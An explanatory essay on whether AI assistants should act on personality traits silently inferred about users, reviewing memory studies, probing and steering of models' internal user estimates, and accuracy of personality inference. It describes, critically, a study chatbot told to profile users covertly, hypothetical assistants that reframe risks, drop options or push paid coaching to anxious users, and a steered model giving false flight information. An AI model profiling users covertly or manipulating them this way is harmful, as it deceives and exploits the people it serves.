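# Should AI assistants act on personality traits they silently infer about users?

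## What it means to infer a trait and act on it

A user's word choice, message length and punctuation, or voice in a spoken conversation, can suggest what the user is like. From these signs, an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can infer that a user is anxious or outgoing, and answer that user differently from others. People do this with each other all the time. Researchers began to automate such inferences around 2005, starting with texts such as blogs, and named the field personality computing. Unlike those early systems, an assistant both infers the trait and gives the advice, so the inference can change the advice without the user knowing.

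In *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (Nautilus, 2025), the philosopher Susan Schneider recounts that OpenAI's GPT-4 offered to describe her based on their past chats. When she agreed, it wrote a showy paragraph about her personality. She argues that chatbots also adjust their tone, complexity and content to the user's personality, and she wants users to demand explicit opt-in consent for such profiling. Her evidence is her own chats and transcripts that worried users email to her. It shows that an assistant will write a personality profile from old conversations, but not how much such a profile changes its answers.

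Acting on a profile can also mean very different things. Suppose a user has two job offers. One is a steady post at an insurance company. The other, at a start-up with about a year of money left, pays a third more. The user writes in short bursts: the deadline is Friday, what if I choose wrong, I can't sleep. The assistant guesses that this person is high in neuroticism, the psychologists' name for a lasting tendency to be anxious, low or self-conscious. It keeps the guess to itself and does one of the following:

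- (a) It softens its tone. The answer opens with some reassurance and then gives the same facts about both jobs that anyone else would get.
- (b) It explains the risks differently. Where it would normally put the start-up's chance of running out of money at one in three, it writes that the company has a two-in-three chance of surviving, or it moves the figure to the end.
- (c) It leaves out the riskier offer. The user asked for help with both, and the answer works through the insurance job only.
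- (d) It pushes a paid coaching service, adding that people who find decisions this hard usually need support.

### From a cue to a changed answer

Each of these versions can involve four steps, which people often treat as one. The assistant picks up a cue, such as a worried phrase. It forms an estimate from the cue, such as "high in neuroticism". It may store that estimate. Finally, it changes its behaviour because of the estimate, which is called adaptation.

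The lens model is psychologists' standard account of how people get from cues to an estimate. The Brunswik Society (2025) gives the example of someone using visible cues to estimate something they cannot yet see, such as tomorrow's temperature or an applicant's future college grades. The model separates how closely each cue is related to the thing being estimated from how heavily the judge relies on it. Judges go wrong when they rely heavily on a cue that is only weakly related to what they are estimating. Funder, in *Accurate Personality Judgment*, divides the process a little differently: the relevant behaviour must be available to the judge, who must detect it and then use it correctly.

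The job-offer messages contain two cues, brevity and worry, and brevity may be a poor one. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), language models played hotel and restaurant customers with assigned personalities. The introverted customers and those low in openness wrote seven or eight words a turn, while everyone else, including the neurotic customers, wrote roughly twelve or more. Even so, the two language models that judged the dialogues identified the introverts no more often than chance. The customers were simulated, so the result concerns how models portray such people, but it is still a reason not to read much into a short message.

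Storage is worth treating as a separate step because it determines how long a mistake lasts. An assistant can discard an estimate when the conversation ends or keep it for later conversations, as with ChatGPT's stored memories. If it keeps "anxious, dislikes risk" from the week of the job offers, that note may affect an answer about pensions in the spring.

The steps can also come apart. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues compared three versions of the system serving the customers. One received no personality information. Another had the instruction to adapt to whatever the customer's behaviour revealed, with no label. The last received the customer's trait outright. Over 9,000 dialogues, the judges preferred cue-based adaptation to no adaptation by 60% to 35%, and the explicit label to no adaptation by 57% to 39%. Head to head, cues beat labels by 52% to 43%. The label did real damage with disagreeable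 customers: two of the three models, told that the customer was disagreeable, became hostile in return, and the judges then preferred the version that knew nothing, by 68% to 32%. So a system can respond well to a worried or rude sentence without anyone handing it a theory of the customer's character. (The experiment did not test whether the cue-based version formed such a theory internally, and it may have.)

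Conversely, an assistant may have a detailed profile of its user and hardly use it. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) gave three language models a range of psychological profiles, along with questions whose answers depend on personal values. The models detected that they had been given a profile, but their answers were nearly the same whichever profile it was.

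### Traits, states and how psychologists measure them

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or behave in a certain way, such as being an anxious person, while a state is a passing condition, such as feeling anxious this Thursday. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) describes states as having the same content as the corresponding traits but applying over a shorter time.

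Languages have thousands of words for personality, but many of the traits they describe go together. Anxious people also tend to be fearful and depressed, and organized people tend to be hardworking. In the mid-twentieth century, psychologists used these patterns to reduce the list to the Big Five: openness (imaginative, curious), conscientiousness (orderly, self-disciplined), extraversion (talkative, assertive), agreeableness (trusting, warm) and neuroticism. According to *Personality Genomics* (2025), this has been the field's standard scheme for over 25 years. Researchers usually measure the traits by self-report questionnaire. The one in *Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts* has 60 items answered on a five-point scale, and each trait score is the average of twelve answers. To measure a state, researchers ask about the present moment, for example whether "hardworking"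 or "lazy" better describes the person right now.

When researchers check a guess against such a score, they usually report a correlation, written r, which is a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two measures rise and fall together. At 0, knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. If two measures correlate at .3, someone in the top half on one has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on the other. At .5 the chance is 67%, and at .9 it is 86%.

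These numbers matter for the job-offer user because each person's behaviour varies so much. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) reviewed studies in which people rated their own behaviour several times a day. The typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than average behaviour varied between people. Behaviour in one kind of situation correlated with behaviour in another at no more than about .3 to .4, so the most talkative people at a party are unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. But when Fleeson averaged each person's behaviour over a week, the averages correlated at around .9 with those from another week. He concluded that traits predict a person's general pattern of behaviour well but are poor at predicting what they will do on a particular occasion.

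Estimates of how much of the variation is stable differ between studies. Lindner, Stieger and colleagues (2023), in *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality States?*, questioned 962 people four times a day for six days. On average, differences between people accounted for only 23% of the variation in Big Five states, and for 26% in neuroticism. The rest was variation within each person over time, plus measurement error. Bauditz and colleagues followed 1,596 people in daily life and found a much higher stable share, from 48% to 58%. The studies used different samples and questionnaires, and a stable share somewhere between a quarter and a half seems a reasonable reading of the two.

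The evidence from written text is less clear. Harry and colleagues scored 5,001 Reddit posts, three from each of 1,667 users, and attributed 26% to 28% of the variation in scores to differences between people. But they had GPT-4o fill in the questionnaires as if it were the post's author, and the two versions of their procedure barely agreed on any single trait (average r of .06). Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, note that separating variation between people from variation within them does not remove measurement noise, so some of the apparent change in a person from post to post may be scoring error.

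If 26% of the variation in neuroticism is stable, then a person's level at one random moment correlates with their own average at about .5 (the square root of .26). Averaging ten random moments would raise the correlation to nearly .9. So even an assistant that read the user's mood perfectly would have only a rough idea of the user's neuroticism after one conversation, and a good idea after ten. But people tend to open an assistant when they have a problem, not at random moments, so an average over many conversations may only describe how they behave at those times.

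The job-offer user is an example. Lindner and colleagues' participants reported somewhat more neuroticism when they were alone and when they were working. Bauditz and colleagues point out that a momentary rise can come from a stressful situation or from a habit of reading neutral situations as threats. The user's Friday deadline for a career decision is plainly stressful. Harry and colleagues make the same point with an invented student, John, who sends his professor one panicked email and one excited email. Anyone who saw only the panicked email would think John was a nervous person.

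### What the user said and what the assistant concluded

Assistants hold several kinds of information about users, and an inferred trait is the least secure of them.

| Kind of information | Job-offer example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | "I have a mortgage" | The user wrote it |
| Remembered preference | Wants short answers with bullet points | The user asked for it earlier |
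| Demographic guess | Probably in their twenties | The assistant worked it out from a mention of a first job |
| Inferred trait | High in neuroticism | The assistant worked it out from worried messages |

The user can quickly check the first three rows, because they know whether they have a mortgage, how they like their answers and how old they are. Neuroticism is harder to check. It is a matter of degree, it is itself usually measured by questionnaire, and many people could not confidently place themselves on the scale. One inference can also affect another. An assistant that takes a user for a young woman may then rate her as more anxious because of a stereotype, based on hardly anything she wrote.

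An inference is silent when the user did not state the conclusion and nobody tells them about it. If the user writes "I've always been an anxious person", the assistant has a stated fact. If the assistant replies, "You sound worried. Would it help to take this slowly?", it has disclosed its inference, and the user can answer that they are fine and just typing on a phone. An inference can also be disclosed while its effects remain silent. Schneider could read her profile and see what had been inferred, but she could not tell from it which of the answers she later received it had shaped. An inference can be silent even if nobody planned to hide it. A model that has learned from human conversation may soften its tone toward worried people without anyone at the company having decided that it should.

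### Why the four cases may need different answers

Softening the tone, case (a), depends little on whether the guess about the user's personality is right. The messages already show worry, and a gentle opening suits a lifelong worrier and a calm person having a bad week about equally well. If the assistant has misread the user, the user gets a sentence or two of unneeded comfort. In Shoaeinaeini and colleagues' simulation, systems that adapted to neurotic customers gave more reassurance and better-tailored recommendations, but they also made more claims that their data did not support, and truthfulness fell overall under both kinds of adaptation. Those systems could change what they recommended as well as how they talked, so the loss may have little to do with tone. Still, an assistant that reassures the user by overstating how safe a job is does more than soften its tone, so it falls outside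 case (a).

With (b), the facts stay the same, but the user's choice may still change. A panicking reader might take in "two in three survive" but freeze at "one in three fail", in which case the rewording helps. The same rewording could also reassure someone who was right to be worried. Whether it is acceptable seems to depend on whether the user ends up with a more accurate idea of the risk, which the assistant cannot determine from its guess about their personality.

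Leaving out the start-up depends far more on the guess being right. A job lasts for years, so only a lasting trait could justify (c), and one conversation is weak evidence of one. The assistant also has to make a second inference, from "anxious" to "would not want the risky job". Psychologists measure the two separately. Harry and colleagues used one questionnaire for the Big Five and another for attitudes to risk, which had its own scales for investment, gambling, health and so on. Plenty of people who worry a lot still take the start-up job. The user will probably notice that half the answer is missing, but will naturally assume the assistant was judging the offer rather than their personality.

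In the first three cases, a more accurate guess generally makes the answer better, or at least less harmful. In (d) it makes the answer worse, because a user who really is prone to anxiety is more likely to be persuaded by the pitch about people who find decisions hard, and to buy a coaching service when they came for help with two job offers. Greater accuracy would therefore strengthen the case for (a) but would not excuse (d).

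## How an assistant forms and uses a picture of its user

An assistant can save a guess about its user, such as "this user is anxious", as a sentence for later conversations. The guess can also exist only as a pattern of numbers inside the neural network while the network processes the conversation. Users can often read and delete the saved sentences. Reading the numbers takes research tools and access to the model's internals, which users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have.

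When an assistant uses a saved sentence, it adds the sentence to the text that the language model receives with the user's new message, and the network converts all of that text into those numbers. So deleting a saved sentence doesn't prevent the model from making the same guess again. If the job-offer user deletes "worries about career decisions" and then sends another panicked message, the model may infer the same worry from that message alone.

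### What ChatGPT saves

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what ChatGPT saves to memory, using chat histories donated by 80 regular users. The users obtained copies of their histories through their right of access under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. ChatGPT saved each memory by calling an internal tool named "bio", and every call left a trace in the history, so the researchers could find each memory and the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories, from 1,058 conversations and 65 of the 80 users.

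Users had asked ChatGPT to save only 84 of the entries, and it saved the other 96% without a request. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", so they would have missed a request like "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". But even if they missed as many requests as they found, more than 90% of the entries would still be unrequested. OpenAI's documentation told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, but a user could easily miss a particular entry.

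Of the 2,050 entries, 52% contained something psychological. GPT-4o labelled the entries using categories from research on how people understand each other's mental states. Two authors labelled a sample by hand and agreed with the model 93% of the time, which suggests that the labels are reliable. The categories are broad, however. Among the psychological entries, 73% recorded a desire, which could be any preference or goal. Emotions appeared in 14%, or about 150 entries. One of the paper's examples, "a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions", could have come from the job-offer user.

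The paper's headline figure is that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote, but this is the average share of a memory's words that also appeared in the user's history. It doesn't show how many memories were guesses, because a long history contains most common words and even a wrong memory could score well. When the researchers compared each memory with only the message that triggered it, the average was 47%.

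Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the history, which is a better test. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some entries rated as unsupported probably came from uploaded files that the judge didn't receive. Others were small inferences, as when a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, and harmless if false, but inferring a taste from a request is the same kind of step as inferring that someone is a worried person from a worried message. The history given to the judge also included earlier memories, so an old guess could count as support for a new one.

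Dash and colleagues point out that ChatGPT mostly saved goals and plans, which tend to last, and fewer passing feelings. This fits OpenAI's stated policy of keeping durable details, which should make the assistant less likely to save "panicking about Friday". Yet it still saved some passing feelings, including that a user "has been feeling lonely at times", with no indication of when this might stop being true.

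### How ChatGPT's memory has changed since

The donated entries came from the older of ChatGPT's two memory systems. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) introduced it as a list of separate saved memories. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and combines what it finds, so the assistant no longer had to save a detail when the user mentioned it. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a new version of that process became the basis of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026. This version revises entries as time passes, for example changing "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore" after the trip.

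Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's recall of facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its correct handling of the passage of time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. Better handling of time should make ChatGPT less likely to keep a permanent note about a user based on one bad week. But OpenAI's examples are things like camera equipment, diet and travel dates, and none of the scores measures whether ChatGPT draws correct conclusions about what someone is like.

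The new system is also harder to inspect. It shows users a summary instead of the individual entries they could read in the older list, though some users can still switch back. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details and that the list of sources below an answer "may not show every factor". Choosing "Don't mention this again" for an item reduces references to it but leaves the original chat in place. The new system is also harder for researchers to study. Dash and colleagues relied on finding the exact message behind each entry, and a summary built in the background from many chats may have no such message. Their percentages describe the older list and may not hold for the new system.

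In an example of memory use from OpenAI's announcement, a user asks ChatGPT for help with a trip to Singapore. ChatGPT has information from earlier chats that the user likes wildlife photography and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. It recommends restaurants that take reservations over the city's open-air food centres, explaining that the user dislikes cramped seating when alone. The explanation lets the user reply that they'd happily put up with cramped seating for good noodles. Without it, the user would not have known what to correct.

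### Keeping memories apart from inferences

In ChatGPT, a saved sentence such as "User likes Nirvana" reads the same whether the user wrote it or ChatGPT inferred it. Other designs distinguish between the two.

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that watches what a person does on their computer, with permission, and draws conclusions from it. It stores two kinds of record. An observation is raw material, such as a screenshot of a wedding invitation. A proposition is a sentence that a language model infers from observations, such as "User needs to buy or rent a suit for the wedding". Every proposition carries some extra information:

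- a confidence score, which is 1.0 for "is invited to a friend's wedding", because the invitation is on the screen, and 0.4 for needing a suit, because nobody mentioned one
- a rating of how quickly it goes out of date, so that "is a PhD student" lasts longer than "is debugging a memory leak"
- links to the observations behind it, with a written explanation of the reasoning

When new observations arrive, the system looks up related propositions and revises them. The user can edit or delete any of them. In such a system, the job-offer user's deadline would be nearly certain and would expire on Friday. "Is worried about this decision" would be fairly safe to assume for now. "Is an anxious person" would have a low score and links to three short messages, so anyone who looked it up could see how little evidence supported it.

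The confidence scores were informative. Eighteen people judged propositions that the system had inferred from their email. On average, they rated 76% of the propositions accurate, and they rated all of those at the highest confidence level accurate. An assistant could use such scores to act only on well-supported conclusions. But the paper's examples mostly concern projects, plans and interests. Email contains a lot of direct evidence about these, and people know, for example, whether they are planning a wedding. The result doesn't establish that the scores would be as trustworthy for personality traits.

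*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to infer something closer to personality, namely the motives behind what people do. The system first groups observations and writes an "insight" about each group, then groups the insights and writes broader ones. A single observation can contribute to several insights. Someone who keeps doing small administrative jobs might be overcommitted if they also volunteer for extra duties, or procrastinating if more important work is piling up.

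The researchers compared these insights with the output of the General User Model, using 174 ratings on a scale from -3 to 3. The insights scored much higher for depth (1.17 versus -0.37) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 versus 1.72). Zhao and colleagues describe this as greater depth without a sacrifice in accuracy, which seems a little generous, though 1.30 is still well on the accurate side. Some loss is unsurprising, because a statement about why someone did something can be wrong in more ways than a statement about what they did.

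The deeper conclusions were also useful. Twelve people let the system observe their computer use for at least four days, then rated actions it proposed to take for them. They rated the actions based on insights as better at meeting their underlying needs and no less useful in the short run. Going beyond the facts therefore has a real benefit, but it also leads to more mistakes. A design that labels its inferences as inferences at least lets someone find those mistakes.

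### How a probe reads a model's internal activity

A model's guess about the user can also affect its responses without ever appearing in its output. Researchers look for such guesses with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal activity.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then passes them through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. In the version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, each list has 5,120 numbers. No single number needs to stand for "this user is a woman", but some combination of them might. Researchers search for that combination as follows:

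1. They collect conversations in which they know the user's gender.
2. They run each conversation through the model and record the list of numbers from one layer at one token, often the last.
3. They find a weight for each of the 5,120 numbers, so that the weighted sum is high for women and low for men.
4. They test the weights on conversations that they held back.

The model itself stays the same throughout. Researchers can also use the weights for steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's numbers that pushes the weighted sum up or down. They then check whether the model's answers change.

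Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, did this for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They couldn't find enough real conversations with labelled users, so they had two language models write about 13,900 conversations with role-played users. Their best probes identified the users' attributes with 94% to 98% accuracy. They trained a separate set of probes for steering and tested them on 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 received pairs of answers, such as one steered toward "male" and one toward "female", and matched them to the right attribute at least 93% of the time.

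The answers could change a great deal. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. This is worse than leaving out the start-up in the job-offer example, because it gives the user false information.

Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that displayed the four estimates beside the chat, with a percentage for each. Users could correct an estimate and have the chatbot answer again. Nineteen people tried it. Nearly half found biased answers by changing the settings. For one user, the chatbot cut a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days when he set his status to low. Five people said the chatbot's guesses about them were uncomfortable to see, but participants still strongly wanted to see them, with an average rating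 of 6.1 out of 7.

After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, which impressed several participants. But a dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right more than 80% of the time, because all 19 participants had a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Over all turns, the estimates were less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%).

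### Is the probe only reading the wording?

The numbers inside a model are computed from the words of the conversation, so they contain much information about those words. If a user mentions being pregnant, a probe can identify her as a woman even if the model never estimates her gender or uses it.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how far this explains Chen and colleagues' results. He trained a classifier on short sequences of characters or words from the conversations, without access to the model's internal activity. It reached 92% to 98% accuracy, about the same as Chen and colleagues' reading probes. The role-played conversations made this easy because the models writing them had been instructed to make the attribute show. Accuracy dropped to between 76% and 90% when Garg trained the classifier on one model's conversations and tested it on the other's. He concludes that the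 probes' accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal picture of the user.

This seems right about reading traits with probes. Chen and colleagues argued that their probes picked up more than the wording because accuracy was generally higher in the model's deeper layers. That argument is weaker now that a classifier that doesn't use those layers does about as well. Garg's test doesn't bear on the steering results, which are separate evidence. They show that certain patterns inside the model change its answers, but not how often those patterns arise and affect answers in a normal conversation without steering.

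A forum post, *What gives you away*, measured how much the probe's reading moved when one feature of a message was changed at a time. It used 520 pairs of messages and a small Llama model. Adding a single emoji switched the gender reading in 15% of the relevant pairs, always from male to female. More complex grammar raised the estimate of education. Writing "I am" instead of "I'm" had almost no effect. Three other models showed much the same pattern, although the size of the effects varied.

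The gender probe rated a neutral message 94% male and "as a mum of three" about 50% male. A commenter suggested that the probe might be at fault for these strange readings, and the follow-up partly supports that. When asked directly after a neutral message, the model answered "male" 78% of the time, while the probe gave 85%. The model tends to assume the user is male, and the probe exaggerates that tendency. The mood probe only partly separated the user's own feelings from the emotional tone of the conversation, so someone who pastes in a friend's panicked message for advice could register as panicked.

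The post also describes a user who asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a long flight. Adding an emoji switched the model's estimate of the user's gender to female, and the answer focused more on anxiety and reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the estimate back to male, the extra reassurance disappeared. This is a single example from a small model, but it shows how a cue can change the answer by changing the model's estimate of the user.

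### Belief Self-Distillation

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) offers a way around two of these difficulties: artificial conversations, and probes that find information the model may never use. Its method aims to recover the model's own estimate of the user, whether or not that estimate is correct, so the researchers don't need to know who the users really are.

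They first have the model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the person seems stressed, sad or emotionally neutral. They record the probability the model gives each option. Because models can favour an option for its position in the list, they repeat the questions with the options in different orders and average the results.

Next they use two copies of the model. The first copy receives the conversation, and a "read map", which is a grid of adjustable weights, compresses its internal numbers at one layer into a much shorter list of 128. The second copy receives only a question about the user. A "write map" expands the 128 numbers and adds them to the second copy's internal numbers, and that copy answers the question. The 128 numbers are its only source of information about the particular user.

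Training adjusts the two maps until the copy without the conversation gives the same answers as the model that read it. The quantity to make as small as possible is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{c,a}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(b_a(c)\,\|\,\hat{b}_a(c)\right)\right]$$

Here *c* is a conversation and *a* is an attribute, such as emotional state. $b_a(c)$ is the set of probabilities the model gives after reading the conversation, and $\hat{b}_a(c)$ is the set the other copy gives from the 128 numbers alone. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all conversations and attributes. Suppose the model gives "stressed" 70% after reading the job-offer messages, and the copy that hasn't read them gives it 20%. This difference raises the average, and training changes the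 maps to reduce that average.

The short list kept nearly all the information that a probe could read from the full set of numbers, and it worked much better for steering. The researchers took pairs of options, such as male and female, calculated the average difference between their lists, and wrote that difference into the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped the model's answer about the user 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering with the full set and 13% for a random change of the same size. The short list's advantage was smaller on two other models, at 23 and 13 percentage points.

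These are flips in the model's answers to questions about the user, the same sort of questions used to train the maps. Holmov and colleagues also give examples of changed film recommendations and stories, but they don't measure how often ordinary advice changes or by how much. Steering was also imprecise. When they changed one attribute, the model's answers about the other twelve flipped 37% of the time on average. The model's internal guess about one attribute may therefore be hard to separate from its guesses about the rest.

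Garg's objection still applies to part of this work. Holmov and colleagues don't compare their probes' reading scores with those of a classifier given only the wording, so the wording might account for much of what the probes read. Wording less easily explains the steering results, since a flip comes from changing the model's activity while the text stays the same.

They also tested whether artificial cues can replace real conversation. Following an earlier method, they put a statement about the user in front of an unrelated request and trained probes on the result. The Llama probes scored 0.99 on similar examples, where 1 is perfect, but 0.43 on the estimates the model had formed from natural conversations. Probes trained on the natural conversations scored 0.70 on those estimates and 0.72 on the artificial examples. Only the probes trained on natural conversations, then, held up on unfamiliar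 material. The "natural" data included about 27,000 conversations from real users, but also another 31,000 adversarial prompts from a safety dataset.

A probe trained to detect a model's picture of its user from explicit statements like "I am a very anxious person" might work perfectly in laboratory tests and still miss whatever the model infers from indirect cues like "the deadline is Friday and I can't sleep".

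Holmov and colleagues also found that a model's estimate of the user's intent affects whether it refuses a request.

### How much of this concerns personality

Very little of the evidence on internal activity concerns the Big Five. Chen and colleagues studied four demographic attributes, and the forum post added mood. Holmov and colleagues' 13 attributes include gender, income, intent, trust in AI and interaction style. The closest to neuroticism is "perceived emotional state", but its options, such as stressed and sad, are temporary states rather than lasting traits. A hostile interaction style might be related to low agreeableness, but people can also be hostile because of something that has just happened, such as the assistant deleting their work.

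Since models can pick up gender from an emoji, they probably pick up something about temperament too. But none of these experiments tests whether a model uses a worried sentence to estimate how worried the person usually is.

Holmov and colleagues could easily add neuroticism to their list of questions, but the result would be hard to interpret. A model that has to choose between "anxious" and "calm" will give some probability to each, even if it had inferred neither beforehand. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of questions shapes what they find. As a complementary approach, they cite decoders that describe a model's picture of its user in ordinary language. These may be better suited to finding out whether that picture includes personality.

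## How accurate personality estimates from text are

Researchers can check a model's guesses about personality by giving it something a person wrote, asking for a score on each Big Five trait, and comparing the scores with the person's own answers to a questionnaire, all without access to the model's internal activity. Reported correlations range from about zero to about .7. In a 2024 experiment in which people used a chatbot as an ordinary assistant, the average correlation was .12.

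### From Facebook Likes to language models

Predicting personality from online activity became widely known through Facebook. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues predicted users' traits from the pages they had Liked. Two years later Wu Youyou and colleagues found that these predictions matched users' questionnaire scores better than ratings by the users' friends did. The idea became notorious in 2018 because of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook data to profile voters.

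Those studies needed many people who had already taken a personality test, so that a statistical model could learn which Likes went with which traits. With a language model, anyone can skip that step by pasting in some text and asking for a personality estimate. Peters and Matz (2023) tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on people's Facebook status updates in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*. The models' scores had an average correlation of .29 with self-reported scores, ranging from .22 to .33.

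Newer models haven't clearly improved on this. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* describes a test of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of Facebook posts. Even after the researchers averaged across both models and both years and corrected for noise in the questionnaire, the correlations ranged only from .18 for neuroticism to .31 for openness.

### Chatbots that ask and chatbots that only answer

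People write Facebook posts for their friends but write to an assistant to get something done. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) tested how much the type of conversation matters. In the study, 566 Americans each exchanged 15 messages with a GPT-4 chatbot. They knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about.

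The researchers gave the chatbot one of three instructions. They told one version to get to know the user and rate their Big Five traits, and "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them". They told another to get to know the user as if meeting them for the first time. They gave the third only the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." GPT-4 then read each transcript and scored the user three times, and the researchers compared the average with the results of a 60-item questionnaire.

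The average correlation was .44 for conversations with the covert assessor, .22 for getting-acquainted conversations, and .12 for conversations with the ordinary assistant, where correlations for single traits ranged from almost zero to .21. The researchers also asked half of the participants to chat naturally and the other half to use the chatbot as they would use ChatGPT. These instructions made little difference, much less than the chatbot's questions did.

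Each of the six combinations of instructions had only about 94 people, so the correlation for a single trait in a single group could easily be off by .2. The drop in correlation from assessor to assistant is too large and too consistent to be sampling error.

Users rated conversations with the assessor about as natural and pleasant as those with the chatbot that was just getting acquainted, and they rated both higher than those with the plain assistant. A company could therefore make its assistant a much better judge of personality by changing a few sentences in its instructions, and users would probably just find it friendlier.

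*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) used more extensive questioning. Participants each had 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, each built around a question such as how they had handled a recent mistake. A separate model then scored each person's 20 transcripts together. The correlations ranged from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion. The individual figures are very rough because there were only 33 participants, but they are similar to the covert assessor's.

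### Consistent answers that are wrong

The largest set of interviews points to much lower accuracy. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used transcripts of interviews with 555 American adults about recent events in their lives, 518 of whom had also completed a ten-item personality questionnaire. GPT-4.1 mini and versions of Llama and DeepSeek scored each person. The highest correlation with the questionnaire results was .25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded .15 on any other trait. Llama's correlations for extraversion and neuroticism were −.10, slightly worse than guessing.

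But the scores were very repeatable. When the researchers ran GPT-4o mini three times on the same transcripts, agreement between the runs ranged from .81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how far it captures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows 60 kilos is perfectly reliable but wrong for almost everyone. The item "is outgoing, sociable" comes close to this. GPT-4o mini's repeated ratings agreed at .93, but the ratings from all three models in the main comparison correlated negatively with what people said about themselves.

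Asking an assistant the same question again is a poor way to check its estimate of someone's personality, and asking a different assistant isn't much better. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an earlier study of 102 interviews in which estimates from GPT-4 and a smaller version of it correlated with each other at .50 or more, but their correlations with questionnaire scores were mostly zero or negative. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, such as associating the wrong speech patterns with extraversion.

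Estimates can also be unreliable, particularly for passing states. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three models repeatedly assess the same call-centre conversations on 213 measures of the customer's state and behaviour. Only 31 met their criteria for stability. An assistant that rates a caller as frustrated on one run and calm on the next may change its tone even though the caller hasn't changed.

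### What training on questionnaire scores adds

In all of these tests, the models judged personality without first being trained on people whose scores were known. Such training doesn't always help. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) reported only correlations below .26, even for small models with extra training. But in October 2026, largely the same team reported far better results.

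Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, returned to the 518 interviews. They first asked GPT-5 mini, a newer model, for scores in the usual way. Its best correlation was .16, for conscientiousness, and for neuroticism it got −.03. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, which means that they trained it further, on 80% of the transcripts together with the correct scores. They tested it on the remaining 104 or so people, and did the whole thing twice:

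| Trait | GPT-5 mini, no extra training | GPT-4.1 mini after training (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .16 | .69 and .72 |
| Agreeableness | .07 | .63 and .63 |
| Neuroticism | −.03 | .42 and .40 |
| Extraversion | −.09 | .39 and .17 |
| Openness | −.03 | −.09 and −.14 |

The improvement is large enough to deserve some suspicion. The questionnaire had only two items per trait, and its internal consistency for conscientiousness was .69 out of 1. Even a perfect judgment of the trait could correlate with such a noisy score at no more than about .83 (the square root of .69). A correlation of .72 would therefore mean that one interview, averaging about 3,000 words, revealed most of what the questionnaire could measure about conscientiousness.

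Another possible explanation is that the model recognized which group each person belonged to and gave everyone in that group a similar score. This could have worked if the groups differed in average conscientiousness. The interviews came from five projects, with firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and members of the public. The questions differed between projects, and a transcript about house fires is easy to tell from one about lectures. One of the team's simpler trained methods did about as well after 82 interviews as after 414, which would fit a shortcut that is quick to learn, although the researchers suggest that untuned settings were partly responsible. They also caution that their findings may not apply equally to any single population. Testing the trained model on firefighters alone would show how much it can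 tell about individuals.

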